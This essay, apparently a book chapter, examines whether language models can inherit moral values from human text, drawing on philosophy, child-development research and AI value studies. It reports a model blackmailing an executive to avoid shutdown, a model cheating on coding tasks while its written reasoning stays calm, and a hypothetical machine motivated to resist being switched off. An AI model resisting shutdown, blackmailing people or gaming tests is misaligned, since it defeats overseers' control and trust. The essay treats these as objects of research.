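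The stakes objection to the inheritance argument is that values guide people's actions because acting on them requires sacrifice and violating them hurts, whereas a system that learned about honesty from text has nothing to lose either way. Some critics therefore doubt that such a system can understand honesty at all. Others think it may understand honesty but won't act on it, or will stop once honesty requires sacrifice.

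### Haugeland on giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland made the claim about understanding in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), complaining that computers "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, he argued that some of what people say makes sense only to someone with a self that guilt, shame or embarrassment can diminish. For example, a translator putting an embarrassing story into German has to see what is embarrassing about it. Haugeland thought that only someone who could be embarrassed can see this, so one can't separate feeling from information processing in language.

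Haugeland's claim has failed as a prediction about what machines could do, because language models translate embarrassing stories well. A defender of Haugeland can reply that the model relies on what embarrassed people wrote and still has no self that embarrassment could diminish. That may be true, but the argument was testable because it linked competence to caring, and a defender who makes this reply abandons that link.

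Recent writers in this tradition tend to accept that machines are competent but deny that they care. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) places Haugeland in a line of critics that began with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. It describes commitment as staking oneself on a project or a relationship without a guarantee. By that definition, a system with nothing to lose can't commit to anything. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) distinguishes the function of emotion, which is to narrow the options a creature has to consider, from its substance, which is "finitude and stakes". On this view, a machine can have the function and work out the best path, but unlike a zebra running from a lion, it has no life to lose and can't care whether it takes that path.

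Mortality explains a zebra's fear of lions much better than it explains honesty. A builder who has poured faulty concrete will be safe in his own house whether he digs it up or covers it over. If he digs it up, he does so because he cares about the people who will live above it, or about not being the sort of man who would cover it over. A critic who traces all caring back to survival still has to explain how concern for one's own survival leads to concern for other people's.

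### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, state the objection in biological terms. They ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A living thing has a goal of its own, since it dies unless it keeps conditions such as its temperature within certain limits. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well the regulation is going. Hunger or pain, for example, warns an animal that something needs attention.

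Man and Damasio propose building machines on the same principle. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that advances in soft robotics could provide the materials and deep learning the computation. The machine would monitor its own internal state, have some sense of its vulnerability and act to reduce threats to its existence. Man and Damasio suggest that it might then come to care about what it does, and would also cope better with a range of environments. This is a proposal for research, which they qualify with "under certain conditions".

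A machine like this would care about itself, but it could protect its own body and still be indifferent to harm to others. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, which is the motive that developers worry about in blackmail tests. A vulnerable body may or may not be necessary for moral values to guide action, but it is not sufficient, because some people feel pain and fear death and still care very little about anyone else.

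### People who know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, impulsive behaviour and a lack of guilt. Psychologists used to assume that psychopaths behave badly partly because they don't grasp moral distinctions. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested this with 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 healthy men.

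The men answered yes or no to 21 dilemmas about whether they would do something harmful, usually for a greater good. In seven dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the other 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to do impersonal harm than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. They also scored similarly on a questionnaire about matters such as the importance of keeping a promise to a friend. Yet a stress test raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other men but not significantly in the psychopaths.

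With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, harming one person would help others. The psychopaths said yes to the harm more often than the comparison groups in eight of these, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four. Cima and colleagues measured judgments, and inferred the "don't care" in the title from the men's diagnoses, their crimes and the stress test.

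Later research has produced mixed results, though most of the differences seem small. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a weak relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* notes that psychopaths very often do as well as other people at sorting words like "theft" and "charity" into wrong and right. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with moral dilemmas, reports that people with more psychopathic traits are less sensitive to moral norms, and calls this finding very robust. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a 2013 study, found that such traits affect what people say they would do but not what they consider acceptable. It is a little odd, then, that Cima and colleagues, who asked "Would you?", found no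 difference. Still, nobody has found a gap in psychopaths' moral knowledge nearly as large as the gap in their conduct.

### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

Damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, can ruin an adult's judgment without affecting intelligence. Such patients make disastrous decisions about money and other people, but in a laboratory they can still say what the right thing to do would be.

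In 1999, neurologists who had studied more than 25 of these patients described two young adults who had suffered similar damage in early childhood. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other at three months. Both had normal intelligence, but they stole, lied, assaulted people and showed no guilt. Their parents were educated and attentive, and their siblings had grown up normally.

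Unlike the patients injured as adults, these two couldn't reason well about morality even in the laboratory. Their answers to Kohlberg's dilemmas were mostly about avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also did badly at a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. After a few losses, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before choosing from a risky deck. The two patients never developed this response, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

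This suggests that people need some kind of emotional warning to acquire moral knowledge as well as to act on it. The patients injured as adults had learned the rules before they lost the warning. The two injured as infants were brought up well without it and apparently learned much less. But language models argue at Kohlberg's highest stages even though their training involved no such warning, so a learner can evidently acquire the rules from text instead. A model is therefore more like the patients injured as adults, in that we can infer little about its conduct from its good verbal answers.

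The comparison is loose. Two patients is a very small sample, and in a later group of seven with early damage, five fitted the general pattern and one had no significant impairment. The cause of psychopathy also seems to differ. In the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, the neurologist Daniel Tranel points out that a typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal on a scan.

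A more important difference is that all these people want things for themselves. A psychopath who knows that fraud is wrong still wants the money. A model that has no concern for others may also have no desire for money, which would make it hard to bribe. The builder's honesty is impressive because £4,000 is at stake, but that money also tempts him to be dishonest. The human cases therefore show that moral knowledge and moral concern can separate, but not that a model without concern would behave like a psychopath.

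### What models state and what they choose

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested more directly whether a model's stated values predict what it does. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to get 132 scenarios, and used 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For each value in each scenario, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then stated whether they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

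GPT-4o's choices contradicted its stated values in 14% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo's did in 19%, with the other models in between. These figures overstate the models' consistency, because the models agreed with most values and usually chose the matching action, so many of the matches would have happened anyway. The study's main score, F1, corrects for this by measuring how well the values a model says it rejects match those it rejects in its choices. A perfect match scores 1, and random answers would score about 0.3. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.18. In nearly all of its mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo said it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Scores also varied with the country in which a scenario was set. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

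Some of the mismatches look much less serious when examined individually. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines, which most people would call management. In a scenario about religion in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, as plenty of loyal people do. The "actions" were also only sentences that the model picked from a pair, so its choices affected nobody.

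In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) came somewhat closer to real conduct by having models write their own replies. They collected 4,941 dilemmas in which somebody asks for advice. For each, a model stated whether good advice would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values. It then wrote one reply straight away and another after four steps of reasoning. A different model judged which values each reply encouraged. The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values on 500 of the dilemmas, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3.

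| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning before replying worsened the match between values and replies in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, because the model cites a value in its reasoning and then fails to uphold it in its reply. But the drops are small, and the one model that improved, Gemini 3 Flash, is the newest, so the problem may already be fading.

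GPT-4o often considered values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply, while it kept security and concern for everyone's welfare more often. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, because it favours socially acceptable answers. If they are right, part of the gap between reasoning and reply comes from some learned values overriding others, rather than from a lack of values that guide action. A person advising a friend may also consider the friend's career prospects and leave them out after deciding that they matter little in that case.

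### Which remedies helped

The researchers tried to close the gap in GPT-4o with a system of several models. One model compared the values in a text with those GPT-4o had stated, another planned corrections, and a third rewrote the text. Rewriting the final reply raised the score from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. When the system corrected the reasoning instead and GPT-4o wrote a new reply from it, the score rose only from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds. Combining both methods gave a score of 0.521.

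The system detected values in the same way as the final scoring, so it was partly correcting replies to fit the test. Human judges provided a more independent check. In blind comparisons, excluding ties, they thought the rewritten replies fitted the stated values better than the originals 65 to 68% of the time. They preferred the corrected version 57 to 60% of the time when the system corrected only the reasoning, and over 70% of the time when it corrected both the reasoning and the reply. The judges therefore saw some benefit from better reasoning that the automatic score did not capture.

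If this result holds up, a developer who wants a model's advice to match its stated values should check the advice itself. Such checks are useful, but like an editor who makes a callous man's letters kind, the remedy that worked best acted from outside. It did not strengthen GPT-4o's attachment to its values.

### The same gap in people

People fail tests like these too. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these places, over 90% of those that answered said they wouldn't accept Chinese guests. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent trainee priests and ministers past a man slumped in a doorway, some of them on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared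 with 10% of those in a hurry. Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb's review *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) estimates that people carry out their intentions only about half the time.

The human studies compared words with deeds, while Shen and colleagues compared one set of words with another. The mismatches of 14 to 19% therefore aren't comparable with the human figures, even though they don't look bad beside them. A fair comparison would give people the same two tasks. People would probably contradict themselves fairly often, because a word like "loyal" can mean quite different things.

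The gaps also seem to have different causes. The trainees in a hurry had something to lose by stopping. The models weren't late, tired or short of money, so temptation can't explain why their choices didn't match their words. It's more likely that their answers changed with the wording of the questions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found a similar gap between models' choices and their justifications, also in dilemmas where the models had nothing to lose. None of these studies tests the stakes objection directly, which would require changing what a model stands to lose and checking whether it still keeps to its values.

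The human evidence also poses a problem for the objection. Having more at stake made the trainees less likely to act on their values. What people give up for a value may show how much they care about it, but it doesn't follow that having to give something up makes them care.

### Strengthening desperation in Claude

The best reply to the objection is that a model can learn from text something that serves some of the functions of caring. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) reported a search for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories, much as other researchers have done for moral categories.

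They then checked that the directions responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they had taken and asked for advice. Only the dose changed between versions. As it rose to dangerous levels, the direction for "afraid" became more active and the one for "calm" became less active. The directions also affected the model's preferences. Given pairs from a list of 64 activities, it tended to choose the one that more strongly activated the directions for pleasant emotions. Adding one of these directions while the model read about an activity strengthened its preference for that activity.

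In Anthropic's blackmail test, with the executive's affair and the planned shutdown, the direction for "desperate" became active when the model read the executive's pleading emails. It became active again as the model noted that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The researchers then steered the model to test whether desperation was driving the decision. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it towards desperation and away from calm raised this to 72%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0% (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*).

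Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but adding a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten the executive with exposure.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Desperation rose with each failed attempt, and when the researchers increased it, the model cheated more. In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Both value-action studies rely only on what a model writes, so they would find no sign of the pressure behind such a choice.

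Anthropic found that the emotion directions come from pretraining and that post-training affects how they activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". People wrote about desperation because they had been desperate, a model learned the pattern by predicting what they wrote, and the pattern now influences what the model does. This is good evidence for one part of the inheritance argument, that a learner without a body or a childhood can acquire states that push it towards one action and away from another.

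### Whether these states are emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think that these states work as emotions do. They argue that an emotion has to reorganise how a creature processes everything else, though they don't require a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and biases memory towards whatever seems threatening, and these effects last for a while. In their view, Claude's desperation only changes which words are likely to come next, as any other feature of the context would. They add that brain researchers have found no consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a single, reliable direction for fear seems to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

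The point about reorganisation is partly a testable prediction. The steps of a model's computation are fixed, as Goldenberg and Gross say, but the weight it gives each earlier word depends on its activations. Desperation might therefore narrow what the model attends to.

Another finding fits their view better. The directions track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is currently producing. While Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they track the widow's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own reactions at the end. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise notes that the directions for a speaker's present emotion overlap with those from stories about other people. If the builder covers up bad concrete, he may feel guilty for years, and knowing this helps keep him honest. Claude does not seem to carry comparable guilt from one conversation to the next.

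The experiment doesn't show that anything matters to Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything, and compares it to a method actor whose understanding of a character's emotions affects the performance. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and say that their actress also uses what she knows about drunks. But the results count against the idea that only a creature with something at stake can have states that drive its conduct. For someone who mainly wants to predict what a model will do, that may matter more than whether it feels anything.

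The experiment also does not show that the states a model inherits are good. Desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat, as it sometimes does people, and the model was most honest when it was calmest. It behaved worst when it acted as though it had the most to lose, which is the opposite of what one would expect if having something at stake were enough to make values guide action. Calm does not fully explain the results, though, because weakening the direction for "nervous" also increased blackmail. Perhaps a little apprehension holds a model back, as it seems to do for people playing cards. A closer test of the stakes objection would be to strengthen or weaken the direction for guilt and measure whether the model became more or less reluctant to harm someone when doing so would help it achieve its goal.

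## Whether values need relationships to form

People usually feel guilty towards somebody in particular. Suppose a seven-year-old boy promises his grandmother to water her tomatoes while she is away, but he forgets and they die. "You promised me," she says when she gets home. He loses only her good opinion, but that makes him miserable, and the next summer he waters the tomatoes. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of reproaches like hers, but the people who wrote them weren't addressing the model.

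One objection to the inheritance argument is that children adopt values from particular people who hold them to account and whose approval matters to them, whereas a model in pretraining learns from strangers who never address it. Psychologists can test whether such relationships help a conscience develop. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that having moral obligations partly means being answerable to other people.

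### How a close relationship might produce a conscience

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has done much of the research on causes. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, review three studies that each followed about 100 families from the child's first years. In the chain of events they describe, a parent responds reliably to a child, and the two enjoy each other's company. The child becomes eager to go along with what the parent wants, and later keeps the parent's rules when nobody is watching and feels bad after breaking one.

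Children who had a warm, responsive relationship with their mothers in the first two years showed more guilt at preschool age, and children whose mothers relied on force showed less. To measure guilt, an experimenter showed each child an object she said was special to her, and the child promised to be careful with it. The object was rigged to fall apart in the child's hands. For the next minute, the researchers recorded whether the child looked away, tensed up or apologised.

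Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, studied eagerness more closely by observing 108 children at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Mothers told the children not to touch a shelf of attractive toys and asked them to tidy up other toys. Some children looked at the shelf, said something like "no-no toys" and turned away by themselves, which the researchers called committed compliance. Others stopped touching the toys when told to but soon drifted back, which the researchers called situational compliance. Each child then spent eight minutes alone with the forbidden toys. The older children also had to finish tidying up alone.

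Committed compliance predicted how well children kept the rules when they were alone, even after the researchers controlled for how forceful the mothers were. The strongest correlation was 0.44, so committed compliance accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in how children behaved alone. Children who showed more situational compliance around the forbidden toys were worse at staying away from them later.

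However, the children had taken on quite narrow rules. After 14 months, a child who willingly left the toys alone was no more likely than other children to tidy up willingly. Eagerness with the mother correlated at only 0.23 with cooperation with another adult. At this age, a good relationship may give a child something closer to "do what Mum says about that shelf" than to respect for other people's property, and something else has to turn that into a general value.

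*Pathways to conscience* (Kochanska, Forman and colleagues, 2005) traced the steps between children's early relationship with their mother and their later conscience. A responsive relationship between 9 and 22 months predicted more enjoyment of the mother's company and more committed compliance at 33 months, which predicted better conduct at 56 months. The relationship also had an effect on guilt that none of the measured steps explained.

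Children differ in how much their conscience depends on their relationship with a parent. Gentle discipline worked best with fearful children, while fearless children developed a conscience mainly when they had a secure attachment or a responsive mother. Kochanska and Aksan suggest that a fearless child isn't anxious enough after misbehaving for a gentle correction to work, and that a harsher one makes the child angry. The child's motive to behave then has to come from wanting to please somebody. If a language model resembles either kind of child, it is probably the fearless one, which counts against the inheritance argument. But a fearless child still has most other human motives, so the comparison may be limited.

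### Whether the relationship is the cause

Most of this evidence is correlational, like the evidence on forceful discipline, and parents pass on genes as well as rules. Kochanska, Kim and colleagues (2013) therefore ran an experiment with 186 mothers, reported in *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families*. They trained about half of the mothers, chosen at random, to let the child lead during play, with plenty of praise and no commands, questions or teaching. The other mothers played as usual. Both groups attended eight play sessions, and the researchers asked them to play at home daily for about ten weeks.

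The researchers scored children's cooperation around a shelf of forbidden toys while the mother was present. Each score was the share of time the child showed committed compliance minus the share of time the child didn't comply.

| Group | Before | After the play sessions | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers trained to follow the child's lead | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mothers who played as usual | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

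Both groups improved. At first, the children whose mothers played as usual improved more, by 0.58 standard deviations compared with 0.31, but only the trained group kept improving afterwards. Children in one of Kochanska's earlier studies, which had no play programme, barely changed between 25 and 38 months, so regular play may help whatever its style. But those families were better off, so the comparison is weak. The experiment only modestly supports the idea that responsiveness itself makes children cooperative, and it didn't test how the children behaved when alone.

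*Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 randomised studies that each changed one thing parents did. Time-outs, in which a child spends a few minutes alone after disobeying, raised observed obedience by 1.72 standard deviations. Briefly ignoring the child raised it by 0.36, and praise had no reliable effect. Most of these studies lasted a single session, so they show how to get a child to obey, and Kochanska found that obedience is a poor guide to conscience unless the child is willing. Still, time-outs may work partly because they take away company the child wants.

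### The Bucharest orphanages

Taking children from their families to see how it affects their values would be unethical, but Romania's state orphanages already held many infants who had no lasting caregiver, because the staff worked in shifts and looked after many children at once. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began there in 2001. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions and drew names from a hat to decide which half would move to foster families and which half would stay. The researchers had found and trained the foster families. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

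Foster care made secure attachment much more common. At 42 months, about 49% of the foster children were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18% of those assigned to stay and 65% of the children who had always lived with their families. At 54 months, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group, 73 in the group assigned to stay and 109 in the family group. The foster children had less anxiety and depression than the children who had stayed, but about as much attention deficit disorder.

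In 2015, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported the finding closest to moral values. They measured callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others, at about age 12. Boys in the foster group had fewer of these traits than boys in the other group, but foster care made no difference for girls. Among the boys, the benefit seemed to come from caregivers who responded when a child was upset, not from warmth in general. This is rare experimental evidence that early care affects concern for other people, though finding the effect in only one sex is a reason for some caution.

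The trial has other limits. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of research on abuse and neglect in institutions, found some risk of bias in all six of the project's reports that it assessed. The trial's researchers also had a policy of not interfering when children were moved later. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, many children assigned to stay in institutions had joined some kind of family by age 12, which probably made the groups more alike.

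A bigger difficulty for the relationships objection is that the orphanages also gave children little conversation, play or variety. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning* reports that deprivation impaired the learning of simple associations, which contributed to later depression and social problems. A child who has trouble learning which actions bring rewards will have trouble learning values from anybody. Other researchers on the project have studied the children's sensitivity to later stress and, in Mens, Jopling and colleagues' *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026), their heart and metabolic health. Foster families supplied talk, toys and individual attention as well as a loving bond, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the bond.

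A language model learns from far more language than any child does, and it has no caregiver. No human group combines those conditions, so we can't infer from the Bucharest results how such a learner would turn out.

### Resentment, gratitude and claims

The philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the best-known account of what people do when they hold each other responsible. Strawson observes that if somebody treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you resent him only if it was contempt. Resentment and gratitude respond to the good or ill will that people show us. Having these feelings towards a person means treating him as somebody we have a relationship with. Strawson calls the alternative the objective attitude, in which we see a person as somebody to manage, cure or train.

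Parents of young children do some of each. Strawson thought, much as Fischer and Ravizza later did, that treating children as responsible helps them become responsible. When the grandmother says "You promised me", she treats the boy as someone who can be held to his word.

Developers literally take the objective attitude towards a model, since they train it. If people become responsible only because others treat them as responsible, training on text leaves out something essential. But Strawson was writing about free will and didn't argue that this is the only way to become responsible. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of holding people responsible as partly consequentialist, meaning that it rests partly on the good this does. On that reading, another process that made an agent equally responsive to other people might work as well.

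Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) takes the stricter view that moral obligations depend on people's authority to make demands of one another and on their being answerable to one another. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that he can stop it. This gives him a reason to move, but the same reason would apply to anyone else who could lift his foot. Or you could demand that he move because he has no right to stand there. That reason depends on your authority to make the demand of him and on his being answerable to you. Darwall argues that no collection of facts about what would be good can create an obligation of this kind.

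The grandmother's complaint is likewise about what the boy owed her as well as the dead tomatoes. A model could learn from text that dead plants are a pity and that broken promises upset people, and still not be answerable to anyone.

Much writing makes demands of whoever reads it. A walker who sees a notice saying "Please shut the gate" doesn't need to know the farmer to understand that the request applies to him. Laws and sermons work in the same way. So a demand can apply to someone who has no personal relationship with its author, provided he takes it to be addressed to him. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what follows the notice, including stories in which the walker leaves the gate open, but doesn't encourage the model to take the request as addressed to itself. An assistant is closer to the walker's position, because post-training teaches it to respond to what people ask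 of it.

### Being told what is right

Learning values from strangers also raises a problem about knowledge. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says it is, and she believes it. Many people find this odd, though they would see nothing odd in her taking the friend's word for a train time.

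Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys explanations of what might be wrong with relying on someone else's word about morality. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or one person can't pass it to another by telling, or relying on another's word damages one's character. Hills has argued that the main thing missing is moral understanding, the ability to give and follow moral explanations and draw moral conclusions from them. Eleanor, who has been told that eating meat is wrong, may now know that it is, but she has no idea whether the same reasons apply to eggs. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", rather than someone who only has access to one.

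The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is better than knowledge alone but denies that this makes trusting others bad. For example, if Eleanor ignored her friend's moral testimony, she would know less and understand no more. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that people can gain understanding from testimony when speaker and listener work together. Hills's *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (2019) distinguishes passing on a conclusion, which gives the pupil second-hand knowledge, from a better kind of teaching, which gives the pupil first-hand knowledge.

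These replies help the inheritance argument, because a corpus contains reasons as well as verdicts. In the forum thread about the missed wedding, people explained why the work trip was a poor excuse. Hills's definition is also about abilities, and models have many of them, including explaining a verdict and applying the explanation to a new case. The models that Li and colleagues trained on documents about cheese drew different conclusions about art and politics depending on which reasons the documents gave. By this standard, the objection largely does not apply to text that includes reasons.

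It does less well against *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, which argues that Hills's definition is too narrow because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. Someone let down by a friend may notice things about broken promises that she had missed in every explanation. A model can learn what such people wrote down about it, but not what only people who have had the experience can recognise.

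The problem of testimony also applies to childhood. A two-year-old who says "no-no toys" has accepted a rule on her mother's word and probably couldn't explain it. If Kochanska is right, children want to keep a rule before they understand it. Models seem to acquire much of the understanding without any obvious wish to keep the rule. The objection that values need relationships is therefore stronger as a claim about motivation than about knowledge.

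### Relationships recorded in text

One reply in the model's favor is that people write about their relationships as they experienced them. The boy may grow up and write about the tomatoes, how his grandmother looked at him, and why he has been careful with promises ever since. Letters, diaries and memoirs contain many such accounts. Anthropic's work on desperation suggests that a model can learn more from them than how to describe a feeling, since patterns learned from human text can drive its behavior.

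But text covers early childhood least well, and that is the period for which Kochanska's evidence is strongest. Accounts of life at nine months come mostly from parents, and a corpus contains few recordings of what parents and toddlers said to each other. Text covers later relationships, such as those between friends, couples and colleagues, much better.

Another weakness is that a base model can play any character. When it continues a story about a boy who is ashamed of letting his grandmother down, the boy cares about her approval, but that concern may end with the story. Aydin and colleagues propose using conversations with a grandfather to raise a model. These would have the same limitation unless training made their narrator the model's own lasting character.

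### Users who thank and scold

Users address an assistant directly when they thank it, give it instructions or complain that it told them something false. "You said this would work" has the form of Darwall's demand, and the assistant can respond as a person would, by admitting the mistake and correcting it. This differs from pretraining and weakens the claim that a model is exposed only to other people's relationships.

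In ordinary use, a complaint leaves the model's internal connections as they were, so the next user meets an assistant that has learned nothing from it. Some products keep notes about a user, which helps, but this is closer to keeping a record than to changing the model's character. Developers can also use conversations in later training, but most of the benefit then goes to a later model, whereas the grandmother's disappointment could improve the boy who caused it. This difference matters on McGeer's reading of Strawson, in which holding somebody responsible is justified partly by its effects.

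Post-training changes the model, but the approval comes from strangers, often through a reward model. Nobody involved has to remember the model's past behavior or expect it to improve. Post-training also rewards willing and grudging obedience alike. Kochanska could tell the two apart only by watching how children obeyed and then leaving them alone with toys they had been told not to touch. A comparable test for an assistant would check whether it behaves the same when it has good reason to think nobody will find out.

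### What adults forget about their own childhood

Most adults remember nothing from before the age of about three, including being fed, played with and first told not to hit. So a defender of the inheritance argument can say that adults stay honest because of how these early relationships changed them, not because they remember them. A model's internal connections likewise keep the effects of training without any memory of it.

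The evidence supports the point about memory. The Bucharest children entered the trial before the age of three, and few of them can remember much from before then, but the two groups of boys still differed at 12. Kochanska and Murray (2000), in *Mother–Child Mutually Responsive Orientation and Conscience Development*, followed 83 children and found that a responsive relationship at toddler age predicted conscience at early school age. The relationship at preschool age did not explain the link, so the earlier relationship apparently had a lasting effect of its own.

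However, people who can do without the memory of a relationship may still have needed the relationship itself. A woman may have forgotten who taught her to ride a bicycle, but she still had to practise on one to learn. The reply succeeds only if training on text leaves a model with the same lasting dispositions that early care leaves in a child, and no experiment has shown that it does.

The comparison also covers only the first few years of life. The boy with the tomatoes is seven. At forty he may still remember his grandmother's face, but he will also have a wife, colleagues and perhaps children who notice when he breaks his word and bring it up later. Some of his reliability may come from his upbringing, and some may come from these people, who would be hurt if he changed. If so, an assistant that starts most conversations with strangers lacks something that adults still rely on.

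## How stable the inherited values are

A language model's values are stable if they hold across situations, under further training, and over long work. The same tests apply to the accountant who found a mistake in her client's books. She should own up whether the client is friendly or rude. She should come back from a course in aggressive tax planning with new techniques and the same honesty. And she should still be honest in the sixth week of a difficult audit, when she is tired and her colleagues have begun to cut corners. Adults don't pass all of these tests either, so it helps to know how well people do.

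### How stable people's values are

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one setting often behaved honestly in another, and the average correlation between two tests was only 0.23. The children did differ in how honest they were overall, though, and later researchers found that a child's average over several tests predicted honesty much better than any single test.

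Adults' stated values are steadier. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, and people who cared more than others about a value at the start mostly still did at the end. Even a major upheaval may change stated values only temporarily. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed people before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Security and concern for everyone's welfare became more important to them after the move, then fell back over the next two years.

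People's values can also change permanently. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College. Most came from conservative families and became more liberal among their teachers and older students. Fifty years later, 73% of them preferred Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of American women of similar age and education. Many had married liberal men and made liberal friends, who presumably helped keep them liberal. So further education can change an adult's values, but at Bennington it took years, and the women could argue with the people who were changing them.

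### Changing the situation

In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 106 models and tried to separate the values a model brings to a question from the influence of the setting. They gave each model 150,000 queries and scored the answers on Schwartz's ten basic values. Some queries included circumstances that might sway the answer, such as economic hardship, social norms, danger to the community or a person's place in a hierarchy, each described at five levels of intensity.

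The circumstances barely affected benevolence (concern for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone). They most affected power, stimulation and hedonism. This is encouraging for the inheritance argument because benevolence and universalism matter most for treating people well. Reasoning before answering made models about 12% less sensitive to circumstances overall, though 13% more sensitive to danger.

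However, these results are answers to survey questions, which may not match how the models behave. In the same study's deliberate attempts to change the values of two small models, a suitable prompt was enough to shift benevolence in both. Benevolence appears to be more stable when a prompt describes hard times than when it gives an instruction.

The stable values also differ from those of a typical adult. Zhang and colleagues compared the models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Most models differed more from the most similar country than any two countries differed from each other, and about half of the 21 models examined most closely varied less in their answers than any national group. The researchers think pretraining and post-training both amplify the values that people describe most favourably. If so, the stable values are closer to people's idea of a good person than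 to the values people actually hold.

### Drifting out of character

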